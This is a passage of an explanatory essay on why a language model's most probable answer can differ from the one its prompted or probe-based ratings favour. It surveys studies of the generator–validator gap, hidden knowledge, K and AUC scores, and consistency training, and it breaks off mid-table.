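# Why a language model's most probable answer can differ from the one it internally rates correct

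## What does it mean for a model to say one answer and rate another correct?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, and it answers a question by producing text that is likely to follow the question. The same network can also score an answer it is given. Researchers can ask it whether the answer is correct and measure the probability it puts on "yes", or they can compute a correctness score from the network's internal states. The answer the model favours when it generates is sometimes not the one its ratings favour. Parts of this gap have different names, chiefly the generator–validator gap and hidden knowledge.

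The gap affects how a wrong answer can be fixed. If a model answers wrongly because it never learned the fact, it needs more training or a search engine. If its weights contain the fact but the model fails to output it, a better way of reading the model might recover it.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, and the reference answer is "Volvo Buses". But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.012. A score that the researchers read from the model's internal states ranked "Volvo" above "BMW". Whether the two rankings conflict depends on what each number measures.

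### From text to probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. At each position in a text, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

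Training pushes these probabilities towards the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. A true answer therefore gets a high probability only to the extent that true answers usually follow such a question. Later training on instructions and human ratings changes them, but they remain probabilities of producing a token, not probabilities that a statement is true.

Most answers run to several tokens, and the probability of the whole is a product:

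P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Here q is the question and a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer a. No factor is larger than 1, so an extra token can never raise the product. The formula also gives the strings "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" separate probabilities, although a human marker would accept either.

A decoding rule uses the probabilities to choose each token the model writes. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, while sampling picks a token at random, in proportion to its probability. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities to pieces of a line of length one. Sampling is like throwing a dart at the line, and greedy decoding is like taking the longest piece. A setting called temperature divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and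 0.5 raises the leading token in the example above from 0.67 to 0.87. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable answer because it picks the most probable token at each step, regardless of how probable the later tokens will be. Suppose one answer starts with a token of probability 0.6 and continues with one of 0.5, while a second answer starts with a token of 0.4 and continues with one of 0.9. The second answer is more probable as a whole (0.36 against 0.30), but greedy decoding produces the first.

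### Inside the network

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce the logits. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, which is a list of 1,600 numbers in that model, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total as the residual stream, and most researchers now use that description. The value of the residual stream at a given layer is called a hidden state.

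Attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, also called feed-forward blocks) both add vectors to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At the current token, it adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from the vectors at earlier tokens. An MLP works on one position at a time and responds to patterns in the vector there by adding further vectors. Some researchers therefore describe MLPs as a memory in which the patterns are the keys and the added vectors are the stored values.

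After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final state into logits. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that, because components add their outputs to the state, each logit is also a sum, leaving aside a rescaling step. The sum has one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. So one component can raise the logit of "Volvo" while a later one lowers it, or raises the logit of "BMW" by more.

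The unembedding can also be used to examine a model's middle layers. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied it to each middle layer of GPT-2 as if that layer were the last. This method, called the logit lens, gives a ranking of tokens for every layer. The earliest rankings often looked like nonsense, the middle ones looked like reasonable guesses, and the later ones settled towards the final output. The lens shows only information that is already in the form of a next-token prediction, and nostalgebraist warned that the layers' states probably hold other information too. One test sentence repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", and GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma". The word ranked low until the last few layers, although the network must have kept it in some form all along.

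Researchers can use a probe to look for information that does not have that form. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers collect hidden states for inputs whose labels they know, such as true and false statements, and train a small classifier to predict the label from a weighted sum of the numbers in each state. If the classifier then sorts new inputs well, the states carry information about the label. This doesn't show that the network uses that information, and Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation.

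### Four scores for one answer

Gekhman and colleagues score every candidate answer in four ways.

The simplest score is the generation score, P(a | q) from the formula above. It is the probability that the model produces exactly the string a when given the question q.

Because the product tends to be smaller for longer answers, researchers often take its n-th root, P(a | q)^(1/n), where n is the number of tokens. This length-normalised probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It can overcorrect, because an answer with an improbable first word and a predictable remainder can have a fairly high average even though the model would hardly ever start with that word.

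In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) obtained a prompted rating by showing a model a question with a proposed answer and asking whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The rating, which they named P(True), is the probability of option A. Gekhman and colleagues use nearly the same prompt but apply softmax to the logits of the two option letters alone. Their rating therefore depends only on the output margin, which is the logit for "correct" minus the logit for "incorrect". A margin of 0 gives a rating of 0.5, and a margin of 3.9 gives 0.98.

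All three of these scores come from output probabilities. The internal rating does not. A linear probe reads the hidden state h that the model reaches after processing the question and the candidate answer, and computes

internal rating = σ(w · h + b)

where w is the list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers trained one probe per layer and kept the layer that did best on a separate set of questions.

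They trained the probe using only questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. That correct answer was the positive example, and a wrong answer to the same question, sampled from the model at a temperature of 2, was the negative one. If they had instead let the model answer many questions and labeled the results, most right answers would have come from questions on familiar subjects and most wrong ones from unfamiliar subjects. The probe might then have learned to detect familiarity, which would be little use for choosing between two answers to one question.

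### Counting pairs: the K score

A probability of 0.1 and a prompted rating of 0.1 aren't comparable, so Gekhman and colleagues compare how the four scores order the answers. For each question, they take every pair of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, and define K as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher. A K of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording for each.

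The candidates are mostly the model's own answers, one from greedy decoding and 1,000 sampled at temperature 1. If the reference answer was not among them, the researchers added it by hand. A second language model then marked each candidate as correct or incorrect. For the Volvo B58, this process gave six different answers.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability | Length-normalised | Prompted rating | Internal rating |
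|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. "Volvo" is more probable than "BMW Group", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis" (a car group), but less probable than "BMW". "Volvo Buses" is less probable than all four. Plain probability therefore ranks the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs.

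Length normalisation reduces the score from three out of eight to two. "BMW Group" is a longer string than "Volvo", so taking the root raises its value more, from 0.001 to 0.114, just above "Volvo" at 0.110.

The prompted rating gives a different result for "Volvo Buses", which scores above "BMW", "BMW engines" and "Stellantis". "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group" at 0.980, and a tie counts as a miss. "Volvo" scores above only "BMW engines" and "Stellantis", which brings the total to five pairs.

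The lower-rated correct answer, "Volvo", has an internal rating of 0.080, which is higher than the 0.065 of the highest-rated wrong answer, "BMW Group", so the correct answer is rated higher in all eight pairs.

The columns show that the phrase "rates another answer correct" is loose. The prompted rating is above 0.9 for four of the six answers, two of which are wrong, and it is slightly higher for "BMW" than for "Volvo". It favors a correct answer only because of "Volvo Buses", which the model never produced in 1,000 samples and which the researchers added to the list. The internal rating is below 0.5 for every candidate, so the probe would reject all six if used as a yes-or-no test. It does put the answers in the right order, in one pair by a margin of 0.015, which is enough for a full K score.

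K also depends on which candidates are on the list. If the list had held only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", all four scores would have reached a perfect K, and the case would have shown no gap. Gekhman and colleagues therefore draw wrong answers from the model's own samples, which include plausible ones such as "BMW".

### K and AUC

Many other studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Like K, it compares pairs of answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. Within a single question, AUC and K are the same except that AUC by convention gives half credit for a tie. The prompted rating for the Volvo question would have an AUC of 5.5/8, or about 0.69, compared with a K of 0.625. Random scores without ties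 would also give an average K of 0.5, so the two scores that measure generation, at 3/8 and 2/8, do worse on this question than random scores would on average.

The larger difference is that researchers usually calculate AUC over a whole dataset, mixing answers to different questions. Suppose a dataset has two questions. On a familiar one, nine correct candidates each score 0.8 and one incorrect candidate scores 0.9. On an obscure one, a single correct candidate scores 0.1 and nine incorrect ones each score 0.2. The score ranks every pair within each question wrongly, so K is 0 for both. But when all twenty answers are pooled, it ranks 81 of the 100 pairs correctly, because the correct answers to the familiar question outscore the wrong answers to the obscure one. The AUC is therefore 0.81, even though the highest-scoring answer to each question is wrong. A high AUC over a mixed dataset can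 thus come from distinguishing easy questions from hard ones.

Neither measure captures calibration, which is whether answers rated 0.9 are correct nine times in ten. When Kadavath and colleagues put more worked examples in the prompt, the calibration of P(True) improved, but its ability to separate right from wrong answers changed much less.

### History: three papers from 2022

The idea took shape in 2022. In June, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI compared how well models write answers, judge them, and describe their flaws, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. To compare the first two, they had a model write two answers, kept the one it judged better, and measured how much this improved on an average answer. It was an improvement on every task the models could do at all. On summarisation, the models were also better at judging than at criticism, and detected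 flaws that their critiques left out; on addition, the reverse was true. In July, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(True) and reported that as models grew, up to 52 billion parameters, self-evaluation improved faster than the answers themselves. In December, Burns, Ye and colleagues studied hidden states in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They searched, without labels, for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. Over ten datasets, this method classified 71.2% of examples correctly, against 67.2% for the models' calibrated outputs. They also tried putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. For most models this made little difference, but UnifiedQA's output accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the hidden-state method rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Researchers have since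 questioned, in work such as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), whether the direction found by such a search always represents knowledge.

### Judging better, holding more, and believing

Discussions of the gap often conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a model judges answers better than it generates them, that its internal states contain more information than its outputs show, and that it "believes" the answer it does not give.

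The claim about judging concerns the generator–validator gap, the part of the gap between the generation score and the prompted rating. Both scores come from the model's ordinary output. For the Volvo question they are 3/8 and 5/8. Such a difference could arise without a hidden store of facts, because the second prompt contains the answer and the model does not have to find it. Disagreement between the scores does not establish the claim, because the judgement may be wrong. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8, and "False" when asked whether 7+8=15. Agreement also proves little, because a model that called every answer true would always agree with its own answers. Li and colleagues therefore randomised their tests, sometimes having the model first write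 a deliberately wrong answer and sometimes putting the options in random order. Showing that a model judges better than it generates requires comparing the accuracy of each score against the facts.

A good prompted rating doesn't support the claim about hidden states and can count against it. If a model's prompted rating ranked answers as well as its internal rating, the model would be better at judging answers than at generating them, but it would have no hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues define a model as having hidden knowledge if its internal rating reaches a higher average K than every score that can be computed from the output probabilities, by more than statistical noise. No experiment can try every such score. They tried the three described above, and the probe beat all of them for each of three models on each of four types of question. Somebody might still find a prompt that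 does as well as the probe, which would mean the knowledge was available from the outputs. The comparison is also uneven, because the probe learns from labelled examples and the prompted rating gets none.

Belief requires more than either. A belief, in the ordinary sense, affects what its holder does and fits with other beliefs, and K measures neither. A probe can detect a property that plays no part in producing the output. Gekhman and colleagues also leave related facts out of their definition, so a model can get a full score for ranking Paris first as the capital of France without being tested on whether Paris is in France. They add that a low rating for one wrong answer may reflect uncertainty, since a model can register that "BMW" is doubtful without having any information about who built the bus. Ranking a whole list of candidates guards against this better than judging each one alone,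 but something other than knowledge can also produce a perfect ranking. Both correct answers to the Volvo question repeat a word from the question and none of the wrong ones do, so a rule that favoured such repetition would also score 8/8.

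## How large is the gap, and which way does it run?

Agreement between a model's answers and its own judgements is the easiest part of the gap to measure because it needs no answer key, but it is also the least informative.

### Agreement between answers and judgements

In 2023, Li and colleagues measured agreement on six tasks. The two ordinary language tasks were answering trivia questions and rewriting a sentence in a given style. Two more tested whether the model followed instructions to reply harmlessly to a harmful question and to stay in an assigned persona when the task conflicts with it. The last two were sums with numbers of up to five digits and a puzzle called plan arithmetic, which gives an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and asks for a change to one number on the left that makes the total 52. (Changing the 4 to a 1 works.) Because the design was randomised, a model that ignored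 the answers would score about 50%.

GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was consistent 76% of the time, about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. That average excludes the harmful questions, to which the GPT models gave the same stock reply every time. GPT-4's consistency varied widely by task, from 95% on trivia questions and 94% on style rewrites to 76% on sums, 62% on puzzles and 52% on persona tasks. GPT-3.5 averaged slightly higher, at 79%, and Alpaca-30B, a smaller open model, averaged 60%.

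In one example, the prompt told a model to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate of gun control. The model broke this instruction and defended the right to bear arms. It then judged its text correctly. When asked which of two personas was more likely to have written it, the model picked the advocate of the Second Amendment.

Li and colleagues also tried to reduce the disagreement by training, with a method they call consistency fine-tuning. They collected a model's answers and its judgements of them, discarded every pair in which the two disagreed, and trained the model on the rest. They then repeated the process with the newly trained model. Nobody had to label answers as right or wrong. Average agreement for Alpaca-30B, now reasoning step by step on the two arithmetic tasks, rose from 65% to 86% after one round and 94% after three. Training on all the pairs resulted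 in 63% agreement.

Accuracy improved much less evenly. On the persona tasks, the share of good answers doubled from 42% to 84%. On trivia, agreement rose from 80% to 96%, but the accuracy of the answers rose only from 66% to 68%, and that of the judgements from 65% to 70%. On the puzzles, the share of correct solutions rose from 44% to 63% in the first round, then fell to 48% by the third, even though agreement kept rising, to 97%. So training can remove nearly all of a model's measured inconsistency and leave it wrong about as often as before.

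### A stricter test: correlation over many candidates

Li and colleagues' test considers only answers that the model has written, and it records only which side the judgement falls on. A model passes if it barely accepts its favourite answer and strongly accepts another one that it would never write. Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, replaced the yes-or-no comparison with a correlation. For each candidate answer they computed two numbers:

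generator log-odds = log( p / (1 − p) )

validator log-odds = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

Here p is the probability of the answer's first token after the question, and P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two replies when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. When each reply is a single token, the second number is the output margin. The researchers computed the Pearson correlation between the two numbers over all candidates and questions. The correlation is 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line, so to reach it a model has to be consistent in its degrees of confidence as well as its verdicts, for both probable and improbable answers.

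Two cases from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, show what the older test misses. The model preferred "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals, but "mammal" as the continuation of "A poodle is a kind of" ranked 554th among all the examples in the data. The model made the opposite error with olives. "Fruit" was the most likely token after "Olives are a kind of", but the model answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

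For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between generator and validator scores was 0.76 on this task of naming categories and 0.58 on choosing synonyms in context. These figures overstate the agreement, because a generator and a validator that are both fairly accurate will score right answers high and wrong ones low, which produces a correlation by itself. Among correct answers alone, the correlation fell to 0.55 for categories and 0.33 for synonyms, and was 0.19 for trivia questions and 0.06 for predicting the last word of a passage.

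Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because generation probabilities must add up to one. "Dog", "breed" and "mammal" have to share the probability of coming after "A poodle is a kind of", while a model can give "yes" a probability near one when asked about each of them separately. A low correlation is therefore weaker evidence of contradictory knowledge than the olive example is. The study also covers only models with two to three billion parameters and scores only the first token of each answer.

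Rodriguez and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of candidates, pushing the validator to rank each pair as the generator did. The correlation rose by 0.32 on average, more than with consistency fine-tuning. Training the generator to follow the validator worked less well. Training the validator this way hardly changed the accuracy of Llama 3.2's generated answers on trivia. With Gemma, the trivia correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.57, but the share of correct answers that the model labeled "yes" fell from 64% to 40%. Gemma also ranked those answers much lower in generation. Their mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, fell from 0.53 to 0.10.

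### How much more a probe finds

Neither study looked inside the model. The fullest comparison of internal ratings with scores from the output is the one by Gekhman and colleagues, from which the Volvo example comes. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. The researchers chose these relations because each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. (A model can often guess somebody's mother tongue from their name, but not whom they married.)

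As in the Volvo case, most of the candidate answers came from sampling the model 1,000 times per question. The researchers dropped about 8% of the questions because every sampled answer was correct, which left no pairs of correct and incorrect answers to compare. They trained the probe on about 2,000 separate questions and used about 200 more to choose the layer.

These questions were difficult for models of this size. Greedy decoding answered 21% correctly, and for 56% all 1,000 samples were wrong. Averaged over the three models and four relations, the probe's K was still 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best output score. A rise from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be a 40% increase.

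The relative gap varied widely between models. It was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, so the average implies about 49% for Mistral if the three models count equally. Llama's gap is small because its prompted rating was good. The prompted rating was the best output score in all twelve cases, and in Llama the probe's lead over the two generation scores was much larger than its lead over the prompted rating. A large part of Llama's gap is therefore between generating answers and judging them, which a suitable question can already reveal, and less of it is hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues suggest training data, training methods or architecture as possible reasons for the difference between models, but did not test any of them.

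In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it in any of 1,000 samples. In 7.2% of the questions, the model also produced no other correct answer and gave the reference answer a generation score below 0.01. These cases make up about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong.

Some of this count is due to luck. A random ranking puts one correct answer above n wrong ones with probability 1/(n + 1), which is 20% for four wrong answers, as in the Volvo case, and 2% for fifty. Labeling errors also affect the count, because one mislabeled candidate can create or destroy a perfect ranking. The average K is less sensitive to both problems, so it is better evidence that the internal ratings carry extra information.

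Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had earlier found signs of the same thing on a wider range of tasks. They had four models, versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, write free-form answers to questions from ten datasets, and trained probes to predict whether each answer was correct. Probes did better when they read the model's state at the token that carries the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", than at the end of the sentence. For Mistral on trivia, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.85.

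The following AUC values compare the probe with two output scores, the lowest token logit within the answer and the prompted rating. All three are taken at the answer itself. Winobias tests whether a model can identify which person a pronoun refers to in sentences that involve gender stereotypes.

| Model and task | Lowest logit | Prompted rating | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trivia | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
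| Mistral, Winobias | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, maths | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Llama, trivia | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Llama, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama, maths | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

The probe wins in every comparison. Its lead is four points for Llama on trivia and thirty or more on Winobias, where Mistral's prompted rating is worse than chance. Much of the Winobias lead depends on training the probe with labels from the same task. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and applied it to another, it rarely beat the logits, except between tasks that call for similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. They conclude that the models have several task-specific signals of correctness and no universal one.

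These AUC values also pool easy and hard questions, which can inflate them. Another of their experiments avoids this by comparing answers to the same question. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one, which raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions. In one such group, the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time and the right one at least once. The probe added almost nothing on questions the model already got mostly right. The size of the gain partly reflects how the researchers formed the groups, because questions selected for mostly wrong answers leave a lot of room for improvement. But the probe could not have found the right answers so often if the hidden states had held no information about which of the 30 were right.

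### When judging is no better than answering

People usually judge answers better than they generate them, but Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, found little sign of this in models choosing among their own answers. They tested fourteen models, from Phi-3-mini to GPT-4-turbo, on four tasks: school maths, trivia, following instructions, and questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each model wrote several answers to a question. The generation score was the quality of an answer picked at random, and the judging score was the quality of the answer the model picked when shown the whole list. Both scores come from the same list, so any difference must come from the model's choice.

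In 54 of 56 experiments, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random one, and in some it was much worse. Llama 2 7B's trivia score fell from 37% to 20%, when picking at random from the list would have kept it at 37%. A lack of information about the answers can't by itself explain a score that far below random. A preference for certain positions or formats could, and so, to a lesser extent, could the rule that gave an unreadable reply the score of the worst answer on the list. Adding more worked examples to the prompt helped somewhat, but neither that nor asking for step-by-step reasoning reliably made judging better than generating.

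The lack of a significant advantage doesn't show that there is none. A model that writes the same answer every time has nothing to choose between, and GPT-4-turbo was already right on 94% of the maths problems, so it had little room to improve. The four models that Jiang and colleagues name as among the strongest improved in 14 of 15 comparisons, which would be surprising if they had no advantage at all, but the gains were at most about two points. Flan-T5-XXL and Flan-UL2 gained more, four to six points on trivia and misconceptions. Their early training consisted of restoring missing pieces of text instead of always predicting what comes next. They also differ from the other models in their training data, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

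The choice of wrong answers affected the gap more than the choice of model did. When the researchers replaced the wrong answers to a trivia question with correct answers to some other question, judging became far more accurate than generating. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 was also sensitive to the wrong answers. It chose the right summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were about something else, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both conditions.

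The paradox in West and colleagues' title is that models outdo people at producing text but do worse at understanding it. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat humans at generating responses but trailed them at selecting the correct one. The models also made mistakes about text they had written themselves. GPT-4 wrote a story whose characters spent years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about it, said they had sketched only one. The study compares models with humans on each skill separately, so it doesn't show that models generate better than they judge, though people often cite it as evidence for this. A model can trail humans at judging and still judge more accurately than it generates.

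Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, concluded more optimistically that judging improves faster than answering as models become more capable. They needed a way to screen proposed answers to unsolved questions, and first tested their method on 500 very hard questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of them correctly, but its verdicts on other models' answers were right 65% of the time. The researchers found the trend "noisier" when they added two more models to the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was better than o3 at answering but worse at judging.

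Comparing 20% with 65% exaggerates the difference, because a verdict has only two possible values and can easily be right by chance, while an answer to an open question has almost no chance of this. In the paper's main test of judging methods, the reported rates imply that only about 13% of the answers were correct. Rejecting every answer unread would therefore have been right 87% of the time, more often than the best method, a long series of checks by two models that reached 85%. The share of approved answers that were correct is a more useful measure. It was 22% for o3 with a simple prompt and 40% for the best method, compared with 13% for all answers. The judgements were informative, but much less so than an accuracy of 65% suggests.

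Nie and colleagues also found bias in the models' ratings. Gemini overrated its own answers, the OpenAI models overrated one another's, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet overrated answers from all the models. A longer sequence of checks removed most of the bias in o3. Without such checks, a model asked to rate a wrong answer can call it correct because the same faulty associations produced both the answer and the rating. A consistency test would count that agreement as a success.

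### Consistency and error in newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, looked for this problem in ten models from five companies, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They asked each model to name the concept behind a benchmark question, such as Bayes' rule, and to produce something with a stated property that depended on that concept. The same model then judged whether its product had the property. In one test, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve the new question. The study covered twelve kinds of test, 491 concepts and 3,951 trials.

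To compare tests with different numbers of options, the researchers rescaled the agreement rate C using the rate p that guessing would give:

adjusted consistency = (C − p) / (1 − p)

A score of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Newer models varied widely on the "none of the above" test, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71 and GPT-5.2 only 0.13. Models did much better at recognising their own examples of a concept, averaging 0.89. As with the older agreement tests, a low score doesn't show which step failed, since a model that wrote a faulty question may be right to reject the intended answer.

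In the second part of the study, Mancoridis and Hitzig measured how often each model repeated doctor-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in clinical cases. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on a medical exam. In the fitted statistical model, a 0.1 increase in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

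The association depends on differences among only ten models. Within a single model, there were not more mistakes on the concepts it handled more consistently (p = 0.66). The association is also much weaker without one of the twelve tests, which checks whether a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. The influence of this test partly fits the medical data, where a common mistake was to give sound general advice but leave out a safety warning or the signs of an emergency. A tendency to say "yes" might also explain part of the pattern, and the authors acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate it from consistency. The result undermines the use of agreement as a substitute for checking answers against the facts, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

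### Which tasks and models show a gap

Judging has the clearest advantage where checking an answer takes less work than finding one. Before its consistency training, Alpaca-30B judged 97% of proposed solutions to the arithmetic puzzles correctly and solved 44% of the puzzles itself. Solving a puzzle requires a search for the right number, while checking a solution takes only two multiplications and an addition. On the persona tasks, Li and colleagues report 82% for judging and 42% for generating. Checking a trivia answer takes no less work than finding one, and there the scores were nearly equal, at 65% for judging and 66% for generating. The judging score is unimpressive because guessing would have given 50%. In style rewriting, generating scored higher, at 89% compared with 75% for judging, although a different model graded the rewrites and the two scales are only roughly comparable.

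On factual questions, Gekhman and colleagues found that prompted ratings ranked answers better than generation scores did for every model, while Jiang and colleagues found almost no benefit on trivia. The results differ largely because the studies used different candidate answers. K gives every distinct answer the same weight, however rarely the model writes it, and Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer when it was missing. Jiang and colleagues used only a few samples, which are mostly answers the model already favours. A model that rates "Volvo Buses" highly but never writes it gets credit for this in the first test but not in the second. The same model may therefore rank a long list of answers better by judging than by generating, yet gain little from reviewing its own first few attempts.

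Model size doesn't predict the gap in any simple way. Stronger models gain slightly more from judging their own answers, but the probe's advantage over the best output score differs fourfold between Llama and Gemma, which have eight and nine billion parameters. The largest commercial models have been tested for the generator–validator gap but not, with probes, for hidden knowledge, because a probe needs access to hidden states. Orgad and colleagues could work only with open models for that reason. Gekhman and colleagues had to sample and mark a thousand answers per question, which limited them to models of nine billion parameters or fewer.

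## Does the model hold a correct rating, or does the measurement create it?

An internal rating comes from a probe that researchers have trained on labelled answers, so its accuracy may reflect the training more than the model. The probe may have learned the task itself, or it may have picked up surface cues that tend to accompany correct answers. Even if the information is in the hidden states, the model may not use it when it answers.

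### Surface cues and controls

For factual questions, the probe can't have learned the answers itself. A linear probe has only a few thousand weights, and Gekhman and colleagues filtered their training questions so that they shared no facts with the test questions, so the weights could not record, for example, who builds the Volvo B58. But the probe could learn that correct answers tend to have a certain length or form, or that they sound more plausible.

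Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how far such cues go in several well-known probing studies. He trained classifiers on the input text alone, using counts of short runs of letters and words, and called their score the floor. The share of the available room that a probe fills is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the ceiling is the best score possible, taken here as 1. On most of the datasets of true and false statements he examined, the floor was near chance. On two sets that compare numbers it was 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those sets shows almost nothing beyond the text. When he trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, the text classifier fell to 0.49 while the published probes reached 0.97, or 94% of the available room. Probes that read a user's age or education from a model's states did badly by this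 standard. They scored 0.94 to 0.98, and the floor was 0.92 to 0.98.

Garg's text classifier is an answer-text baseline, one of three common controls for surface cues. The second is to hold out whole groups of examples, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising a type of problem from its training. The third is to give the model only the candidate answer, without the question or premises, so that any remaining success must come from the answer itself.

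None of these controls addresses the second objection. Testing whether a model uses the information requires changing its hidden states and observing the output.

### A model that always answers yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) applied all three controls in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* and added a comparison with the model's own output margin. They mainly tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model with 0.6 billion parameters. In each trial, they gave the model a list of premises and a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO.

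The trials used 30 proof patterns, each 8 to 16 steps long and written out for 20 subject areas, for a total of 600 cases. Every case appeared once with the true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion that differed from the true one by a single change of meaning. Most foils reversed a claim, and others swapped two things, such as a module and an application.

Qwen3-0.6B answered YES on all 1,200 trials, which gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. It also answered YES to 503 more foils that the researchers produced by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options made no difference.

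A probe on the hidden states from the same trials reached an AUC of 0.964. The researchers trained it on 29 of the proof patterns, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this for every pattern. They chose the layer using only the training patterns. Word overlap between premises and conclusion scored 0.759, and a separate model that turns text into vectors scored 0.642. On 73 foils that used the same words as the true conclusion, apart from a few grammatical changes, the probe reached 0.897. It scored at most 0.60 in the first few layers and about 0.95 by layer 16, which suggests that the network computes the information instead of copying it from the wording.

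In the candidate-only control, which removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, compared with 0.962 when they were present. Much of the score therefore reflects how plausible the conclusion is by itself, and negated sentences are especially easy to spot. The best evidence that the model uses the premises comes from foils that swap the roles of two things. On these, the candidate-only probe fell to 0.592, while the full probe still reached 0.915.

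Although the model gave the same answer every time, its output margin, the logit of YES minus the logit of NO, had an AUC of 0.887 without any probe or training. Most of the ranking was therefore already present in the output, which makes this case weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it first appears.

### How a good ranking produces a constant answer

When a model has to choose between YES and NO, only the sign of the output margin matters, and a positive margin gives YES. The AUC instead depends only on the order of the margins. In the following invented example, three conclusions are true and three are false.

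| Conclusion | Output margin | Probability of YES | Answer | Margin minus 2.6 | New answer |
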